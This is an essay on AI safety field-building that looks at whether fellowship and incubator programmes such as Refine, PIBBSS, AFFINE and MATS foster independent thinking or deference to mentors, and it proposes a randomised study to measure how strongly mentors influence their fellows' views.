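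Shallow Review's *Black-box safety* lists only three papers for AE Studio's agenda. That could be a reasonable result, because anyone who tries unlikely ideas should expect most of them to fail, but we can't judge without knowing how many ideas the company tried and dropped. By August 2026 it was hiring for this work and offering to turn its alignment research into systems for governments. Consulting income makes the company less dependent on the field's main funders, although its customers may come to influence what it studies.

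Kidd, an influential supporter of these attempts, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should run more programmes like Refine, the residency and AE Studio's. Oliver Habryka replied that he was most excited about founders who had already shown good strategic judgement, usually by writing in public. Otherwise, he expected young people who start something in AI safety to end up selling vaguely related products to AI companies.

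### What independence costs

People who work outside established agendas risk repeating others' mistakes. Shimi accepted some of this risk, arguing that newcomers need not know all the earlier literature because the field has more breadth than depth and a few key ideas matter more. But he later recommended starting with a broad tour of that literature. PIBBSS also became less willing to accept people without graduate-level research experience. Both changes make a programme more productive, but they also favour people who need the least help to think for themselves.

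There is only weak evidence that programmes without mentors produce less. Refine's participants, guided by one generalist, averaged about five posts each, while PIBBSS's first cohort had specialist mentors and still wrote too little. Deadlines for written reports and more experienced fellows seem to have helped PIBBSS most.

Pressure to be independent can also do harm. Nanda once believed that he had to find the "one true agenda" before he graduated, and he writes in his slides that the stress almost made him give up on AI safety. He has noticed similar beliefs in others, such as that everyone else's confidence must rest on an excellent inside view, or that people aren't allowed to do safety work until they have one. Shah, who often encourages people to form inside views, asked what fraction of those people have these problems. Nobody seems to know. The field would have lost a valuable researcher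 if Nanda had given up, and people who did give up for this reason are unlikely to have written about it.

Other newcomers may pretend to be more independent than they are. If having an inside view is admired, a fellow gains by presenting her mentor's opinion as her own conclusion, and a programme that rewards originality gives her a reason to exaggerate her disagreement. The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long theory seminar for 30 people in 2026, faced a similar problem. They replaced most teaching by mentors with an app through which participants offered to explain topics to one another. They also promised not to judge anyone on output, but participants did not believe them. The organisers concluded that people in such a setting "will try to optimize for whatever it is that you secretly want".

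The organisers' solution was to say that they wanted ambitious theory and nothing empirical. That probably reduced the guessing, but it also told 30 people which sort of work to value. Participants later rated the seminar's effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10. This high score shows that their views changed a good deal, but not whether they had thought for themselves or adopted the organisers' outlook.

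### A test that fellowships could run

No one appears to have tested any of these attempts against a control group. The published results are organisers' judgements and surveys of people who chose to take part. The surveys are weak evidence, because nearly everyone who spends a month or more on something in interesting company will say it was worthwhile.

A large fellowship could do better without giving anyone a mentor they did not want. Applicants would rate streams out of ten instead of ranking them, so that ties are possible. When two mentors want an applicant who rated them equally, staff would toss a coin to choose between them. Before the programme, every fellow and mentor would privately answer the same questions, such as how likely interpretability is to catch a deceptive model in time. Fellows would answer again in the last week, and once more a year later, when they depend less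 on a reference. Mentors would never see the fellows' answers.

Suppose one mentor says 70 percent and the other says 30. At the end, the first mentor's fellows average 58 percent and the second's average 46. The mentors' 40-point disagreement has then produced a 12-point gap between otherwise similar people, so the measure of influence is 12/40, or 0.3. It would be 0 if mentors had no effect and 1 if fellows copied them exactly.

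If fellows' answers typically vary by 20 points, detecting a 12-point gap reliably would take about 88 fellows. Adjusting for their first answers could cut this to about 45. If a quarter of the fellows in a cohort of 120 had suitable ties, each cohort would supply 30, so two would be enough, and MATS runs three a year. The result would apply mainly to people without a strong preference between mentors, but those are the newcomers most likely to defer.

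To tell whether fellows deferred to their mentors or were persuaded by good arguments, the final survey could ask each fellow what finding would most change her mind and by how much. Reviewers who did not know her mentor could grade the answer. The survey could also ask fellows to predict things that will be known within months, such as the results of planned experiments. If the fellows whose views moved furthest towards their mentors' also forecast best, the field would have less reason to worry about deference.

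The same study could test Nanda's exercises by giving them to a random half of all fellows in the first week. A single cohort might show whether the exercises help people say what would change their minds. Finding out whether they halve a mentor's influence, from 0.3 to 0.15, would take about 700 fellows with tied preferences, so several fellowships would have to pool their results. Incubators are even harder to test. If 10 percent of Refine's participants would produce a new agenda, compared with 2 percent of similar people who didn't take part, a reliable comparison would need about 135 participants, or 27 cohorts of Refine's size, and as many people in the comparison group.
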